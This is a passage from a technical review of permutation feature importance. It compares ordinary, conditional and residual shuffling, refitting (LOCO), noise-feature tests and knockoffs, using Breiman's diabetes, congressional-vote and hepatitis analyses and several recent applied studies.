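| Strobl and colleagues, 2008 | Coefficient | Coefficients | Forests | Too high |
| Kimes | Being the one feature that generates the outcome | That feature's effect | Forests | True feature falls, neighbours rise |
| Hooker and colleagues | True function's score | Coefficients | Forests and neural networks | Too high |
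| Gregorutti and colleagues | Link with the outcome when taken alone | That link | True function, checked with forests | Too low |

Strobl and colleagues always set the correlation to 0.9, and they compare correlated features with independent features that have coefficients of the same size.

As explained in the theory section, only the fitted model can raise the scores when the coefficients are held fixed. If each feature's association with the outcome is held fixed instead, the true function's score falls.

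The same score can seem too high by one standard and too low by another. Suppose two features each have variance 1 and a covariance of 1 with the outcome, and their correlation with each other is 0.9. In the best linear predictor, each has a coefficient of $1/1.9$, or 0.53, and the true function's score for each is 0.55. In a regression on one feature alone, the coefficient would be 1 and the score 2. If a forest gives each feature a score of 0.9, a researcher who goes by coefficients will say that correlation has inflated the score by about 60%, while one who goes by each feature's own link with the outcome will say that it is less than half what it should be. Nicodemus and colleagues found forest scores that fell between these two standards.

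Forests followed the curves of Gregorutti and colleagues but inflated the scores in the experiments of Hooker and colleagues. These results are compatible because the curves show a large trend, which is visible even if the scores are somewhat inflated. With a covariance of 0.7, the true score for each of two features falls from 0.98 when they are uncorrelated to about 0.25 when they are nearly identical, and a moderate inflation would not hide a fourfold fall. In the ten-feature experiment, the true scores of $x_1$ to $x_5$ are equal, so even a slight inflation changes the ranking.

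The studies that kept coefficients fixed are also limited because their correlated features never had effects in opposite directions. If $x_1$ had a coefficient of 1 and $x_2$ a coefficient of −1 in the ten-feature equation, a one-unit rise in $x_1$ would go with an average rise of only 0.11 in the outcome. Trees that compare features one at a time would gain little from splitting on either, so both could score far below their values under the true function.

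## Real data: what refitting the model showed

On real data, an analyst can check a large drop in accuracy by refitting, which means training a new model without the feature, or with only that feature and a few others, and comparing its accuracy with the original model's. Breiman did this in 2001 for the top-scoring features in three datasets, and the results differed across the three.

### Diabetes: a high score that added almost nothing

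The diabetes data contain eight features for each of 768 people, and the forest sorts the people into two classes. When Breiman shuffled each feature in turn, feature 2 scored highest by far, followed by features 8 and 6. He then trained new forests on one or two features and averaged the error over 100 runs, each holding out a random 10% of the people.

| Features in the forest | Error |
|---|---|
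| All eight | 23.1% |
| 2 only | 29.7% |
| 2 and 8 | 29.4% |
| 2 and 6 | 26.4% |

Adding feature 8 to feature 2 lowered the error by 0.3 points, or about two people in 768. Adding feature 6, which had the lower score of the two, lowered it by 3.3 points and closed half the gap to the full forest. Breiman explained this with his example of two identical features: feature 8 carries some of the same information as feature 2, so it has little to add once feature 2 is in the model. (The sentence that introduces this explanation names feature 6 as the one that is no help. That must be a slip, since his figures and the rest of the passage point to feature 8.)

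Breiman also repeated the shuffling with a forest whose trees split on random combinations of three features, and found the relative sizes of the scores "fairly stable". Stable scores therefore don't guarantee that a high-scoring feature adds anything to the others.

He did not, however, refit the forest with only feature 8 removed. A feature that adds nothing to feature 2 alone can still help in combination with a third feature, and feature 8 is one of the six that together account for the last 3.3 points after features 2 and 6. The refits show that feature 8's score greatly overstates what it adds to feature 2, but they don't show how much the full forest would lose without it.

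### Congressional votes: one feature that was enough

The second dataset records how 435 members of the US Congress voted on 16 issues, and the task is to tell Republicans from Democrats. Vote 4 stood out because shuffling it tripled the forest's error. Breiman then trained a forest on vote 4 alone and got an error of 4.3%. Elsewhere in the paper, his forests with all 16 votes have an error of about 4.1%, which means they misclassify roughly one fewer member of Congress.

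Here the large drop did identify a feature that carries nearly all the useful information. But while the refit shows that vote 4 is sufficient, it doesn't show that vote 4 is necessary. Breiman did not report results for a forest trained on the other 15 votes, which might do nearly as well if members vote along party lines on many issues.

The shuffled result does limit how much worse it would have to be. Someone who had lost the records of vote 4 could fill the column with random values and go on using the old forest, which would then misclassify about 12% of members. A good model of the other 15 votes should therefore be wrong no more often than that. The same argument works for any model. Let $L(f)$ be the model's expected loss, and let $L^*_{-j}$ be the lowest expected loss that any predictor could reach without feature $j$. The old model with a random column $j$ is one such predictor,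 so

$$L^*_{-j} - L(f) \le \mathrm{PI}_j.$$

This is another reason to trust a small drop. If a column scores near zero, it is possible to predict without it about as well as the current model does with it. A better model might still have found a use for the column, and the result applies only to removing one column at a time. A large drop gives only a high upper limit on how much accuracy must be lost without the feature, and the actual loss could be anywhere below that. In the diabetes data, for instance, feature 8 could have a high score and still be nearly useless.

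### Hepatitis: two features that stand in for each other

In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) reanalysed the records of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died. Each record has 19 features. Predicting that every patient survives gives an error of 20.6%, so a useful model has to do better than that. Breiman compared a random forest with logistic regression, a standard linear method for estimating the probability of a yes/no outcome.

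| Method | Features used | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Predict survival for everyone | None | 20.6% |
| Logistic regression | All 19 | 17.4% |
| Logistic regression | 7 and 11 | 22.9% |
| Logistic regression | 12 | 15.7% |
| Logistic regression | 17 | 19.3% |
| Random forest | All 19 | 12.3% |
| Random forest | 12 | 14.3% |
| Random forest | 17 | 14.3% |

Features 12 and 17 stood out when the forest's features were shuffled. Each gave an error of 14.3% by itself, and a forest with both did no better. The two are highly correlated, and Breiman concluded that either one provides "virtually all of the predictive capability". That slightly overstates the result, since the full forest improves on the 20.6% baseline by 8.3 percentage points and a single feature by 6.3, about three quarters as much. The remaining two points amount to three patients, too few to determine whether the other 17 features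 contribute anything.

Both features are informative, but either makes the other redundant, so it would be wrong to read their high scores as two separate findings. Both scored high because the forest's trees used both. In scikit-learn's tumour example, by contrast, so many measurements overlapped that shuffling any one of them made little difference.

The logistic regression shows the opposite failure. Analysts usually judge its features by dividing each coefficient by its standard error, which ranked features 7 and 11 as the most important. A regression on those two alone did worse than predicting survival for everyone. Breiman then shuffled each feature in the held-out patients, as he had for the forest, and neither 12 nor 17 was among the three highest scores. Yet the regression had an error of 15.7% with feature 12 alone, compared with 17.4% with all 19 features. Deleting one of the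 correlated pair and refitting changed little.

Breiman blamed the weakness of the model, which lowered the baseline error by only about three points. The limit for classifiers in the section on small drops supports his explanation. At an error rate of 17.4%, a shuffle could change up to 35% of the predictions without lowering accuracy. A low score is therefore very weak evidence about which features even this regression relies on, and weaker still about which features predict death from hepatitis. Breiman also concluded that more accurate models generally give more reliable information about the process behind the data. But accuracy is not sufficient, because equally accurate models can rely on two correlated features to different degrees.

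Persi Diaconis and Bradley Efron had earlier drawn 500 random resamples of the patients and repeated the selection of important features in each. None of the four features originally selected appeared in more than 60% of the resamples, and they warned against taking that selection too seriously. Breiman replied that either feature 12 or feature 17 could take the same place in the selection, which lowered both frequencies, and that one or the other appeared in seven of the ten resamples their article listed. In a comment published with Breiman's paper, Efron reported that feature 12 or 17 appeared in 60% of the full set, hardly more than the 59% for feature 19 alone, which Breiman's forest had not singled out.

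Efron asked in what sense any of these features was "important". Breiman replied that the question had puzzled him on and off for some time and that importance had no satisfactory theoretical definition. He suggested that a feature might count as important if deleting it seriously harms accuracy, but immediately noted that this fails for a correlated pair, because deleting both may do a lot of harm even when deleting either one does none.

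### Leaving a feature out

Statisticians later turned this kind of check into formal methods. *LOCO* (Tibshirani, 2018) describes one that Tibshirani developed with Jing Lei and others, called "leave one covariate out", where a covariate is a feature.

1. Split the rows into two parts.
2. Train a model on the first part with every feature.
3. Train another on the same rows, with the same algorithm, but without feature $j$.
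4. For each row in the second part, work out how much larger the absolute error of the reduced model is.
5. Report the median of these differences, with a confidence interval.

In symbols, the method estimates

$$\theta_j = \mathrm{median}\big(|Y - f_{-j}(X)| - |Y - f(X)|\big),$$

where $f_{-j}$ is the model trained without the feature. The analyst tests both models only on real rows, so hypothetical inputs play no part. The confidence interval is valid for any learning algorithm and any distribution of the data, even in small samples. The price is one extra round of training for each feature, and the rows in the second part are not available for training.

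Using the median protects the result from a few extreme errors, but it hides, even more than an average does, features that matter only to a minority of cases.

Tibshirani also notes that the results depend on the algorithm and on how many rows go into each part. In his example, 200 rows have 500 features, and only the first five affect the outcome. The lasso selected all five for testing, along with 16 useless ones, while the 20 features tested for a random forest included only three of the five. A more basic limit is that the interval applies only to the two models trained on one particular set of rows. With other rows, the lasso might keep a different member of a correlated pair, and the results for both features would change. Tibshirani described it as an open problem to construct an interval for the algorithm's behaviour over all possible training sets without assumptions about the data.

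He also considers a version that does not depend on an algorithm. It compares the best possible predictor with and without the feature:

$$\phi_j = \frac{E\big[(Y - E[Y \mid X_{-j}])^2\big] - E\big[(Y - E[Y \mid X])^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}.$$

This is the share of the outcome's variance that only feature $j$ can explain, which is the total Sobol index that Bénard and colleagues recommend. In the theory section's example of two features correlated at 0.95, it is 0 for the useless $X_2$ and only about 0.05 for $X_1$, the one feature that affects the outcome. Removing both features would reduce the explained share by 0.5.

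Redundant features therefore score near zero under refitting by definition. In the yes/no example with two identical features, leaving out either one and retraining does not lower accuracy with any sensible algorithm. A near-zero score is the right answer for someone deciding whether to stop collecting one of them, but it is misleading for someone who wants to know which features carry information.

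Removing features in groups solves the problem if the analyst knows which groups to try, but the 19 hepatitis features can form 171 pairs and 3,876 sets of four.

When a model has few features, retraining it without each one in turn takes little compute. For *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes*, Pagliaro and La Barbera retrained three kinds of tree model on simulated telescope images, leaving out one feature each time. They measured performance by a quality factor, the share of gamma rays a model keeps divided by the square root of the share of background events it lets through. With a single telescope and 11 features, removing the image's width lowered the random forest's quality factor of 4.04 by 1.03.

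With several telescopes and 15 features, the forest lost 1.44 out of 5.79 when the width was removed. LightGBM, which grows trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of those before it, lost only 0.13 out of 6.73. Its largest loss, 1.02, came from removing a feature that records an angular distance. Retraining had removed the problem of hypothetical inputs, but the ranking of features still depended on the algorithm.

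Removing the image's density lowered the models' scores by up to about 0.3, even though no information was lost, since density is calculated from the brightness, width and length, which the models still had. A tree splits on one feature at a time, so it needs many splits to approximate a ratio, and a ready-made density column probably makes those splits unnecessary. The results are preliminary and have no margins of error, so part of the loss may be due to chance. In either case, a loss after refitting need not mean that the feature contained information the other features lacked.

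### Shuffling and then retraining

An analyst can also replace a feature with noise, instead of deleting it, and retrain the model. *Getting Better from Worse* (Mentch and Zhou, 2020) describes a test of this kind that Lucas Mentch and Giles Hooker published in 2016. The analyst divides the features into a group to test and a group to keep. The null hypothesis is that the outcome depends only on the features in the group to keep. The analyst trains one forest on the original table and another on a table in which randomised values replace the features under test. The test then checks whether the two forests' predictions at a set of test points differ by more than chance would allow.

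Shuffling is the easiest way to make the replacement values. The second forest trains on the shuffled rows, so it is not extrapolating. It can also learn to ignore the shuffled column and rely on correlated ones, so redundant features again score near zero. Each group tested requires two forests, plus whatever is needed to estimate chance variation. Coleman and colleagues later proposed a version that requires less computation and tests the difference by swapping trees between the two forests.

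The developers of both tests preferred replacing features to deleting them and warned that deletion could produce spurious results. According to Mentch and Zhou, neither group explained why in detail.

### When pure noise improves a forest

Mentch and Zhou found an explanation by adding useless features to a model. They generated tables of 100 rows in which five features affected the outcome, then added between 1 and 250 columns of random numbers. They trained bagged tree ensembles, which are like random forests except that each tree may choose among all the features at every split. They repeated each setting 500 times and measured the error on 1,000 new rows.

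When the outcome was very noisy, adding random columns improved the predictions. In the noisiest setting, where even a perfect predictor could have explained only about 1% of the outcome's variance, the error kept falling as columns were added. With about 25 of them, the ensemble had a lower error than the best random forest trained on the five real features. In a less noisy setting, where a perfect predictor could explain about 12%, the benefit peaked at around 50 columns and then declined. With even less noise, unrelated columns made the predictions worse, but columns correlated with a real feature could still help, even though they contained no additional information about the outcome.

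Mentch and Zhou also tested the effect of adding columns to 14 real datasets. They tuned the number of added columns and their correlation with the real features, and they added extra noise to the outcomes. As the noise increased, the ensembles with added columns soon outperformed ordinary bagging on 12 of the 14 datasets.

Noise helps because it restrains a model that would otherwise fit its training rows too closely. Some useless columns will look good by chance and win splits, so each real feature appears in fewer trees and has less influence on the average. When the data are very noisy, much of that influence was error. For linear models, a theorem by Kobak and colleagues makes the effect exact. Take least squares with more features than rows, where many sets of coefficients fit perfectly and the usual choice is the smallest. Let $X$ be the table of real features and $N$ a table of $q$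 noise columns, each with variance $\lambda/q$. The coefficients on the real features are

$$X^\top (XX^\top + NN^\top)^{-1} Y.$$

As $q$ grows, $NN^\top$ approaches $\lambda$ times the identity matrix, and the expression becomes the formula for ridge regression with penalty $\lambda$. Adding many low-variance noise columns therefore indirectly penalises large coefficients.

Refitting a model without a useless feature can make it worse. Mentch and Zhou showed this using a significance test by Williamson and colleagues, which compares a model's squared error with and without a group of features. They trained on 500 rows and tested on two sets of 1,000. In the noisiest settings with many noise features, a group of pure noise features was significant nearly 30% of the time instead of the expected 5%. They caution against reading much into the exact rate, which depends on the data and the power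 of the test.

Replacing the noise features with fresh draws from the same distribution brought the rate back to about 5%, because the noise then regularized both models equally. With real data, however, nobody knows that distribution, and shuffling a column, the obvious substitute, gives the wrong one whenever features are correlated. Mentch and Zhou took noise features correlated at 0.7 with the real ones and replaced them with independent noise. The test then declared the noise features significant very often in all but the noisiest settings, and more often as their number grew. In Hooker and colleagues' simulation, retraining forests on shuffled noise features also made those features look significant too often.

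Mentch and Zhou accept that a significant result shows that the model predicts better with the features than without them. They consider it a mistake to infer from this that the features carry information about the outcome. They suggest asking whether a feature is "essential", meaning that it improves the model by more than a suitable random substitute would.

Breiman's diabetes refits lacked such a control. He grew his trees to full size without pruning, and a full-size tree on a single feature closely follows chance patterns in the training rows. Almost any second column might therefore have improved the forest's accuracy a little. The 3.3-point gain from adding feature 6 is probably too large for that to explain, but a forest trained on feature 2 and a column of noise would have settled the question.

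### How recent studies word their results

Researchers still publish permutation scores without such checks. Four papers from 2026 illustrate how differently researchers word their conclusions, but four are too few to show how common each practice is.

In *Stratifying the Digital Divide*, Kalamadi, Srinivasavaradhan and colleagues (2026) combined about 170 million internet speed tests with census data from six US metropolitan regions. They used random forests to predict each neighbourhood's connection quality from nine features. They write that features that "cause a larger drop in accuracy are considered more important", and they conclude that racial composition predicts download speed better than income or education does.

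As precautions, they ignored any model that explained less than 10% of the variance and required each score to beat a baseline obtained by shuffling the outcome instead of a feature. Contrary to their claim, this baseline can't deal with features that score well only because they are correlated with another predictor. Such features are still related to the real outcome, so they will pass easily.

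Their features also include the White, Black and Asian shares of each neighbourhood's population, which cannot add up to more than 100%. If shuffling gives a Black share of 60% to a neighbourhood that is 80% White, the forest has to make a prediction from shares that add up to at least 140%. Kalamadi and colleagues read a score of 0.10 as a loss of about 10% of predictive accuracy, but population density scored as high as 1.182 in San Antonio, and a model cannot lose more than 100% of its accuracy. Scores above 1 are possible if the measure is $R^2$, which falls below zero when predictions are worse than always guessing the average.

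Kalamadi and colleagues interpreted low scores just as directly. Neither age nor gender passed their filters, and they took this to show that predictors found nationally do not necessarily carry over to neighbourhoods. But some of the models behind these scores may have explained little more than a tenth of the variance, and a weak model can easily miss a feature that matters. They do say that their results are associations, and that a high-ranking feature may be a proxy for something they did not measure.

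Klingwort, Leach and Burger (2026), in *Performance of models for monitoring sustainable development goals from remote sensing*, used permutation importance to back up a regression. They collected 86 accuracy figures from 20 studies that classified satellite and aerial images, and asked which characteristics of a study went with high accuracy. Of 14 characteristics, the regression picked out only one, the share of cases in the most common class. They then reported that permutation importance "confirmed" this feature as the most important. Their conclusion is plausible without the shuffling, since a model can get high accuracy just by predicting the most common class when most cases belong to it. But the shuffling does not independently confirm the regression, because both used the same 86 figures.

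Lemay and Bastin (2026), in *Prediction of airport on-time performance*, are more careful in places. They trained models on about 650,000 flights at a large international airport and wrote that a substantial drop "suggests" a feature is important for accurate predictions, which is a claim about the model. For departures, the two features with the highest scores were whether the previous flight at the gate had been late and the walking time from security. They proposed that the airport might give priority flights the nearer gates and called for more research, but did not claim that long walks delay flights. They made a stronger claim about the previous flight's lateness, which they said highlights a key opportunity to improve punctuality through better gate allocation and faster turnarounds.

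Lemay and Bastin retrained their models, but only to discard features. For the models that predict whether a flight will be late, they kept every feature that scored above zero, trained again and reported the new accuracy. A useless feature that the model happens to use has about an even chance of scoring above zero, so this rule keeps many of them. The retraining also doesn't show how much accuracy the models would lose without the walking time. They calculated the scores on the same test flights they used for the final evaluation, which can make the final accuracy look slightly better than it is.

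In *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes*, Pagliaro and La Barbera give the clearest warning of the four. They report permutation scores for gamma-ray images, then explain that shuffling one feature at a time tests the model on combinations "that never appear in nature". They take the scores to describe what a trained model relies on, and recommend retraining without a feature to find out how much performance would drop without it.

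## Method comparisons: shuffling that keeps inputs realistic

Retraining without a feature avoids hypothetical inputs, but it describes new models. To interpret a large drop in accuracy in the model already in use, an analyst can measure how far the shuffled rows lie from the training data, or replace the feature's values only with plausible ones so that the model does not have to extrapolate.

### Checking the shuffled rows

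In *TRIP*, Foote and Krizanc (2025) propose a check for random forests. It measures how far a shuffled row lies from the training rows in the leaves it reaches, since those rows determine the forest's prediction.

1. Before training, add a column of random numbers between 0 and 1, and grow the forest on the enlarged table.
2. Shuffle feature $j$, send each row down every tree, and average its distance to all the training rows that share its leaves.
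3. Restore the column, shuffle the random column instead, and measure the same distance.
4. Subtract the second distance from the first for each row, and average over the rows.
5. Swap the two distances at random within each row's pair, many times over. The p-value is the share of these swaps that give a more extreme average than the real one.

The random column provides a baseline, because even a real row lies some distance from its neighbours in a leaf. Shuffling a feature independent of all the others produces rows as typical as real ones, so their distances should match this baseline. A small p-value means the shuffled rows lie further from the training data than chance would explain.

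Foote and Krizanc tried the test on four simulated designs, with 500 rows, ten datasets per design and 25 shuffles of each feature. In one design, the outcome was the sum of eight features plus a little noise, and two of the features had a correlation of 0.75. The p-values for that pair lay between 0.0001 and 0.0002, while the medians for the six independent features were well above 0.5. Another design used the sine and cosine of the same random angle as the pair. Their correlation is zero, but each determines the other up to its sign, and the test flagged them too. The result was unclear for weakly related features with a correlation of 0.25, where the middle half of the p-values ran from about 0.3 to 0.75.

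The paper treats conditional scores as the truth and judges the ordinary scores against them. This is only partly fair, because the two can differ even without extrapolation error. In the design with a correlation of 0.75, each feature in the pair would score 2 under ordinary shuffling and $2(1 - 0.75^2) = 0.875$ under conditional shuffling, even with a perfect model. The sine and cosine design is better evidence because the true function scores 1 for each feature under both kinds of shuffling. The large gap that Foote and Krizanc found there must therefore come from the fitted forest or from the way they computed the conditional scores.

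A small p-value also doesn't prove that a score is inflated. Suppose a forest never splits on $x_2$, which is closely correlated with $x_1$. Shuffling $x_2$ leaves every row in the same leaves, so the score is zero. But each row's $x_2$ is now far from its neighbours' values, so the test will give a small p-value. A large p-value is more useful when there are plenty of rows, because it makes extrapolation an unlikely explanation for a large drop. The result also depends on units, since a length contributes far more to a distance in millimetres than in metres. Foote and Krizanc leave the choice of distance measure to later work.

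The test fails when there are many features. With 50 to 150 rows and up to 250 features, the p-values of dependent features rose towards those of independent ones under every distance formula tried, because one odd value adds little to a distance summed over hundreds of features. They suggest first combining the features into a smaller set. For a prostate cancer dataset, they reduced 630 genes to seven weighted combinations and found signs of extrapolation for three, though with only 34 test patients. A biologist can't tell which gene to study from an importance score for a combination of about 90 genes.

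For models that aren't tree-based, Borgonovo and colleagues plot the distribution of predictions before and after the shuffle. If the shuffled rows produce predictions far outside the range of real outcomes, the model is extrapolating badly. The plot can't rule out bad extrapolation in a random forest, because a forest's predictions are averages of training outcomes. They stay within the range of those outcomes even when they are wrong in regions with no training data.

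### Conditional shuffling changes the question

Conditional shuffling replaces each case's value of feature $j$ with one drawn from cases that have the same other features. In the example with gender and pregnancy, men could only receive "not pregnant". The score is again the rise in average loss.

The null hypothesis behind this test is weaker than the one behind ordinary shuffling because it requires only that $X_j$ be independent of the outcome given the other features. If that is true, exact conditional shuffling leaves the joint distribution of the whole table unchanged, so the expected score is zero for any model, even one whose predictions are erratic in low-density regions. In the theory section's example, $Y = X_1 + \text{noise}$, the useless $X_2$ has a correlation of 0.95 with $X_1$, and the fitted model is $0.5X_1 + 0.5X_2$. Ordinary shuffling gives $X_2$ a score of 0.475, while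 exact conditional shuffling gives it 0.

A large conditional drop therefore supports a stronger conclusion than a large ordinary one. The expected conditional drop is zero if the model ignores the feature or if the feature adds no information about the outcome beyond what the others provide. A drop too large to be due to chance means the model uses the feature and the feature carries information about the outcome that the others lack.

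A small drop in accuracy after conditional shuffling is poor evidence about what the model uses. If two features are identical, the only plausible replacement for a value is the value itself, so conditional shuffling changes nothing. Both features then score zero under every model, including the model that outputs $x_2$ and loses 50 points of accuracy when $x_2$ is shuffled freely. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) warns that two highly dependent features may each be important under ordinary shuffling and still get very low conditional scores. An auditor using conditional shuffling to check whether a lender's formula relies on a prohibited field could get a score of zero even if the formula uses only that field.

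Small conditional scores do help in deciding which features to stop measuring. The section on refitting showed that the accuracy lost without a feature is at most its ordinary permutation importance. The loss is also at most the conditional score, which uses replacement values that depend on the other features. For $X_1$ in the example, this lowers the upper limit on the loss from 0.525 to 0.0975. The actual loss is 0.0725, the difference in error between the best predictor without $X_1$ and the fitted model.

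### Shuffling within groups of similar cases

Few real datasets contain enough cases whose other features match exactly, so analysts have to approximate. Strobl and colleagues proposed conditional shuffling for random forests in 2008, using the trees to form the groups.

1. Choose the other features that are associated with feature $j$.
2. In a given tree, collect every cut point on those features, such as "age over 50", and extend each cut across the whole space to form a grid of cells.
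3. Shuffle feature $j$ among the tree's out-of-bag rows, but only within each cell.
4. Measure the rise in error and average it over the trees.

The conditional subgroup method of Molnar and colleagues works with any model. *Conditional Feature Importance for Mixed Data* (2022) describes it as dividing the data into groups, so that features are distributed similarly within each group but differently between groups, and then shuffling within each group. Because the group definitions are readable, the analyst can also report an ordinary importance score for each group. The method assumes that the data separate into such groups.

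Shuffling within coarse groups still produces some unrealistic inputs. The table applies grouping to the even mixture of $X_1$ and $X_2$, assuming both are normally distributed. To score one feature, the analyst sorts the cases by the other and divides them into equal groups.

| Shuffling | Score of $X_1$ | Score of $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Across all cases | 0.525 | 0.475 |
| Within quarters | 0.157 | 0.066 |
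| Within tenths | 0.115 | 0.019 |
| Exactly conditional | 0.0975 | 0 |

Shuffling within groups as coarse as quarters removes most of the false importance of $X_2$, but a test on enough data would still find the remainder significant. Finer groups help until they contain too few cases. Dividing ten other features into quarters creates more than a million cells, and shuffling changes nothing in a cell with only one case.

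The analyst therefore has to choose how strictly to condition. *Conditional permutation importance revisited* (Debeer and Strobl, 2020) provides a threshold for how strongly another feature must be associated with feature $j$ before the method conditions on it. Depending on the threshold, the score is closer to what feature $j$ adds to the other features or to its association with the outcome on its own. *Conditional Feature Importance with Generative Modeling Using Adversarial Random Forests* (2025) offers a similar setting for a method that draws the replacement values from a forest trained to generate synthetic rows. Different settings could produce different rankings from the same model and data, so a conditional score means little unless the setting is reported with it.

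Nicodemus and colleagues computed conditional scores for the twelve-feature equation described in the simulations section. When each split could choose among three or eight features, the independent $x_5$ and $x_6$ scored higher than the correlated $x_1$ and $x_2$, although all four have coefficients of the same size. They called this inflation and noted that neither the ordinary nor the conditional scores matched the equation. But the conditional scores should not match the coefficients. Because $x_1$ is correlated at 0.9 with three other features, those features leave only 13% of its variance unexplained, and the true function's conditional score is 6.6 for $x_1$ and 50 for $x_5$. The ranking they found is therefore correct for conditional importance.

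### Shuffling residuals

Fisher and colleagues avoid groups by modelling the feature itself. The analyst trains an extra model to predict $X_j$ from the other features, written $g(X_{-j})$, and subtracts the prediction from each real value. What remains is the residual, the part of the feature that the others don't explain. The analyst shuffles only the residuals and adds them back:

$$X_j' = g(X_{-j}) + \text{another case's residual}.$$

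*Exploring the neuromagnetic signatures of cognitive decline*, a study of dementia, used this method with ridge regression as the extra model and 500 shuffles for each split of the data.

The new rows are realistic only if the residuals are interchangeable between cases. Suppose again that 30 of 500 women are pregnant and none of 500 men are. The extra model predicts 0.06 for a woman and 0 for a man, so a pregnant woman's residual is 0.94. If a man receives that residual, his new value for pregnancy is 0.94, which is impossible. Borgonovo and colleagues found a milder form of the problem with two features spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a correlation of 0.95. Shuffling residuals kept the new points much closer to the real ones than ordinary shuffling did, but some still fell outside the region the data occupy. For example, a case with a predicted value of 0.97 might receive a residual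 of 0.1, which would put it at 1.07.

Their remedy is to convert every column to normal scores first.

1. Replace each value by the point at the same percentile of a standard normal distribution. A value at the 90th percentile of its column becomes 1.28.
2. Predict the scores of feature $j$ from the scores of the other features, and take the residuals.
3. Shuffle the residuals and add them back to the predictions.
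4. Convert each new score back to the value at that percentile of the original column.

Every value now stays within its column's range. Borgonovo and colleagues also prove that the new rows follow exactly the same distribution as the real ones if a Gaussian copula describes the features. This condition requires the normal scores to jointly follow a multivariate normal distribution, so that their correlations capture all the dependence between the features.

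The sine and cosine pair shows what happens when the assumption fails. The average sine is zero at every value of the cosine, so the extra model predicts zero for every case and the residual is the sine itself. Shuffling the residuals is then the same as ordinary shuffling, and the new points fill the square instead of staying on the circle. Each value is still within its column's range, but many of the combinations are unrealistic, like a child who is retired.

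### Knockoffs

Knockoffs are synthetic copies of the features, generated without using the outcome, so that swapping any column with its copy leaves the joint distribution of all the columns and copies unchanged. The copy of a blood pressure column has the same relation to age and weight as the real column, but it adds no information about the outcome beyond what the real features contain. To score blood pressure, the analyst replaces the real column with the copy and measures the rise in loss. *Exploring the variable importance in random forests under correlations* describes Watson and Wright's significance test, which is based on this comparison and works with any kind of model.

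Hooker and colleagues also tried knockoffs in place of shuffled values in their simulation of retraining with useless features. The useless features came out significant about 5% of the time, as intended. However, the simulated features were normally distributed and the software generated their knockoffs from a multivariate normal distribution, so the test did not show how knockoffs perform when the assumed distribution is wrong.

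Borgonovo and colleagues say that ordinary knockoffs fail to preserve the features' distribution in most realistic cases and can therefore still lead to extrapolation. They apply the same conversion to normal scores before generating the knockoffs, and their guarantee again depends on the features having a Gaussian copula.

### The ten-feature case again

In Hooker and colleagues' ten-feature simulation, conditional scores moved the correlated pair $x_1$ and $x_2$ down the ranking, as refitting did. The linear case explains why. For a linear model with coefficient $b_j$, the conditional score is

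$$2b_j^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X_j \mid X_{-j}),$$

whereas the ordinary score has the feature's full variance in place of the variance left over once the other features are known. Dividing by the leftover variance would recover the squared coefficient, if that is what the analyst wants. Hooker and colleagues computed the conditional distribution exactly, which they could do because they had generated the data. They acknowledge that this is rarely if ever possible in practice.

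Borgonovo and colleagues reran the case with their estimated versions. They generated 2,000 rows, trained a linear regression, a neural network and a random forest, tested them on 2,000 new rows, and repeated this 50 times. At a correlation of 0.9, the true function's score for $x_1$ and $x_2$ is 0.167 under ordinary shuffling and 0.033 under conditional shuffling. Conditional shuffling therefore ranks both features below $x_7$, which scores about 0.04 under both methods.

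| Replacement for $x_1$ or $x_2$ | Regression and neural network | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shuffling | Near 0.167 | Above 0.167 |
| Shuffled residuals after conversion to normal scores | Near 0.033 | Roughly 0.033, more variable |
| Knockoffs after conversion to normal scores | Near 0.033 | Roughly 0.033, more variable |

The difference between 0.167 and 0.033 can't be the effect of extrapolation for the regression and the neural network, although Borgonovo and colleagues present it that way. Both models explained about 99% of the variance, and their mean squared error of about 0.01 was no larger than the noise. They had learned the equation almost perfectly, and 0.167 is the score for the equation itself when $x_1$ varies freely. Only the forest, which explained 85% of the variance, had an ordinary score that was too high for the question being asked. The rest of the difference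 comes from asking a different question. The simulation also met the Gaussian copula assumption exactly, since Hooker and colleagues had built the correlation that way.

The same paper tests two indices based on accumulated local effects, which measure how predictions respond to small changes. The analyst divides the feature's range into $K$ intervals, moves each real case to the two ends of its interval, and records the difference between the two predictions, so the rows stay close to real cases. One index averages half the squared difference. For a linear model and a feature that ranges from 0 to 1, this is $b_j^2/(2K^2)$, so refining the grid from 10 intervals to 20 cuts the score to a quarter. In the experiment, the values and ranking from this index were both far from those of the true conditional scores.

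The other index divides each difference by the width of the interval to give a slope. It ranked the first five features equally, so the correlation between $x_1$ and $x_2$ did not affect their ranking. Borgonovo and colleagues compare this result with the true conditional importance, but the ranking is correct for anyone who judges importance by coefficients, and the method produced it without creating rows in the empty corners. Local measures can still miss a feature's effect, as Hooker and colleagues illustrate with a model whose output jumps at a threshold. If few real cases lie near the jump, the slope is close to zero almost everywhere, even though the feature separates low predictions from high ones.

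### House prices in Boston

Extrapolation made a much larger difference in a dataset of 506 Boston neighbourhoods, where the outcome is the home price in thousands of dollars, with a variance of 84. Borgonovo and colleagues trained three models on 13 features. The most accurate, with an $R^2$ of about 0.92 on test data, was a linear regression that also included the product of every pair of features.

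Under ordinary shuffling, the regression's top feature was the share of land zoned for large lots, with a score of about 220. Always predicting the average price would give a squared error of 84, so the regression did far worse on the shuffled rows than a model that ignores every feature. The crime rate scored about 95. After the analysts restricted the shuffle to residuals converted to normal scores, the zoning feature scored 0.72 and the crime rate 0.65, while highway access and the property tax rate ranked highest.

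The product terms probably explain the enormous scores. Mase and colleagues plot the same two columns and show that a neighbourhood can have many large lots or a high crime rate, but hardly ever both. The product of the two is therefore small in nearly all real rows, which makes its coefficient hard to estimate from the data. Shuffling creates rows where both values are high, and the regression multiplies them. The random forest can't multiply them, and its scores changed much less when Borgonovo and colleagues restricted the shuffle. For the neural network, the ordinary score of highway access was about four times the residual-based one. The model with the highest $R^2$ of the three extrapolated worst.

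The two restricted methods also disagreed. For the share of large lots, knockoffs gave a score of 54, which is 75 times the residual-based score of 0.72. Both methods guarantee that the new rows follow the real distribution if the data follow a Gaussian copula. A Gaussian copula does not produce an L-shaped relationship like the one between large lots and crime, so the guarantee probably applies to neither score.

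### Averaging models before scoring them

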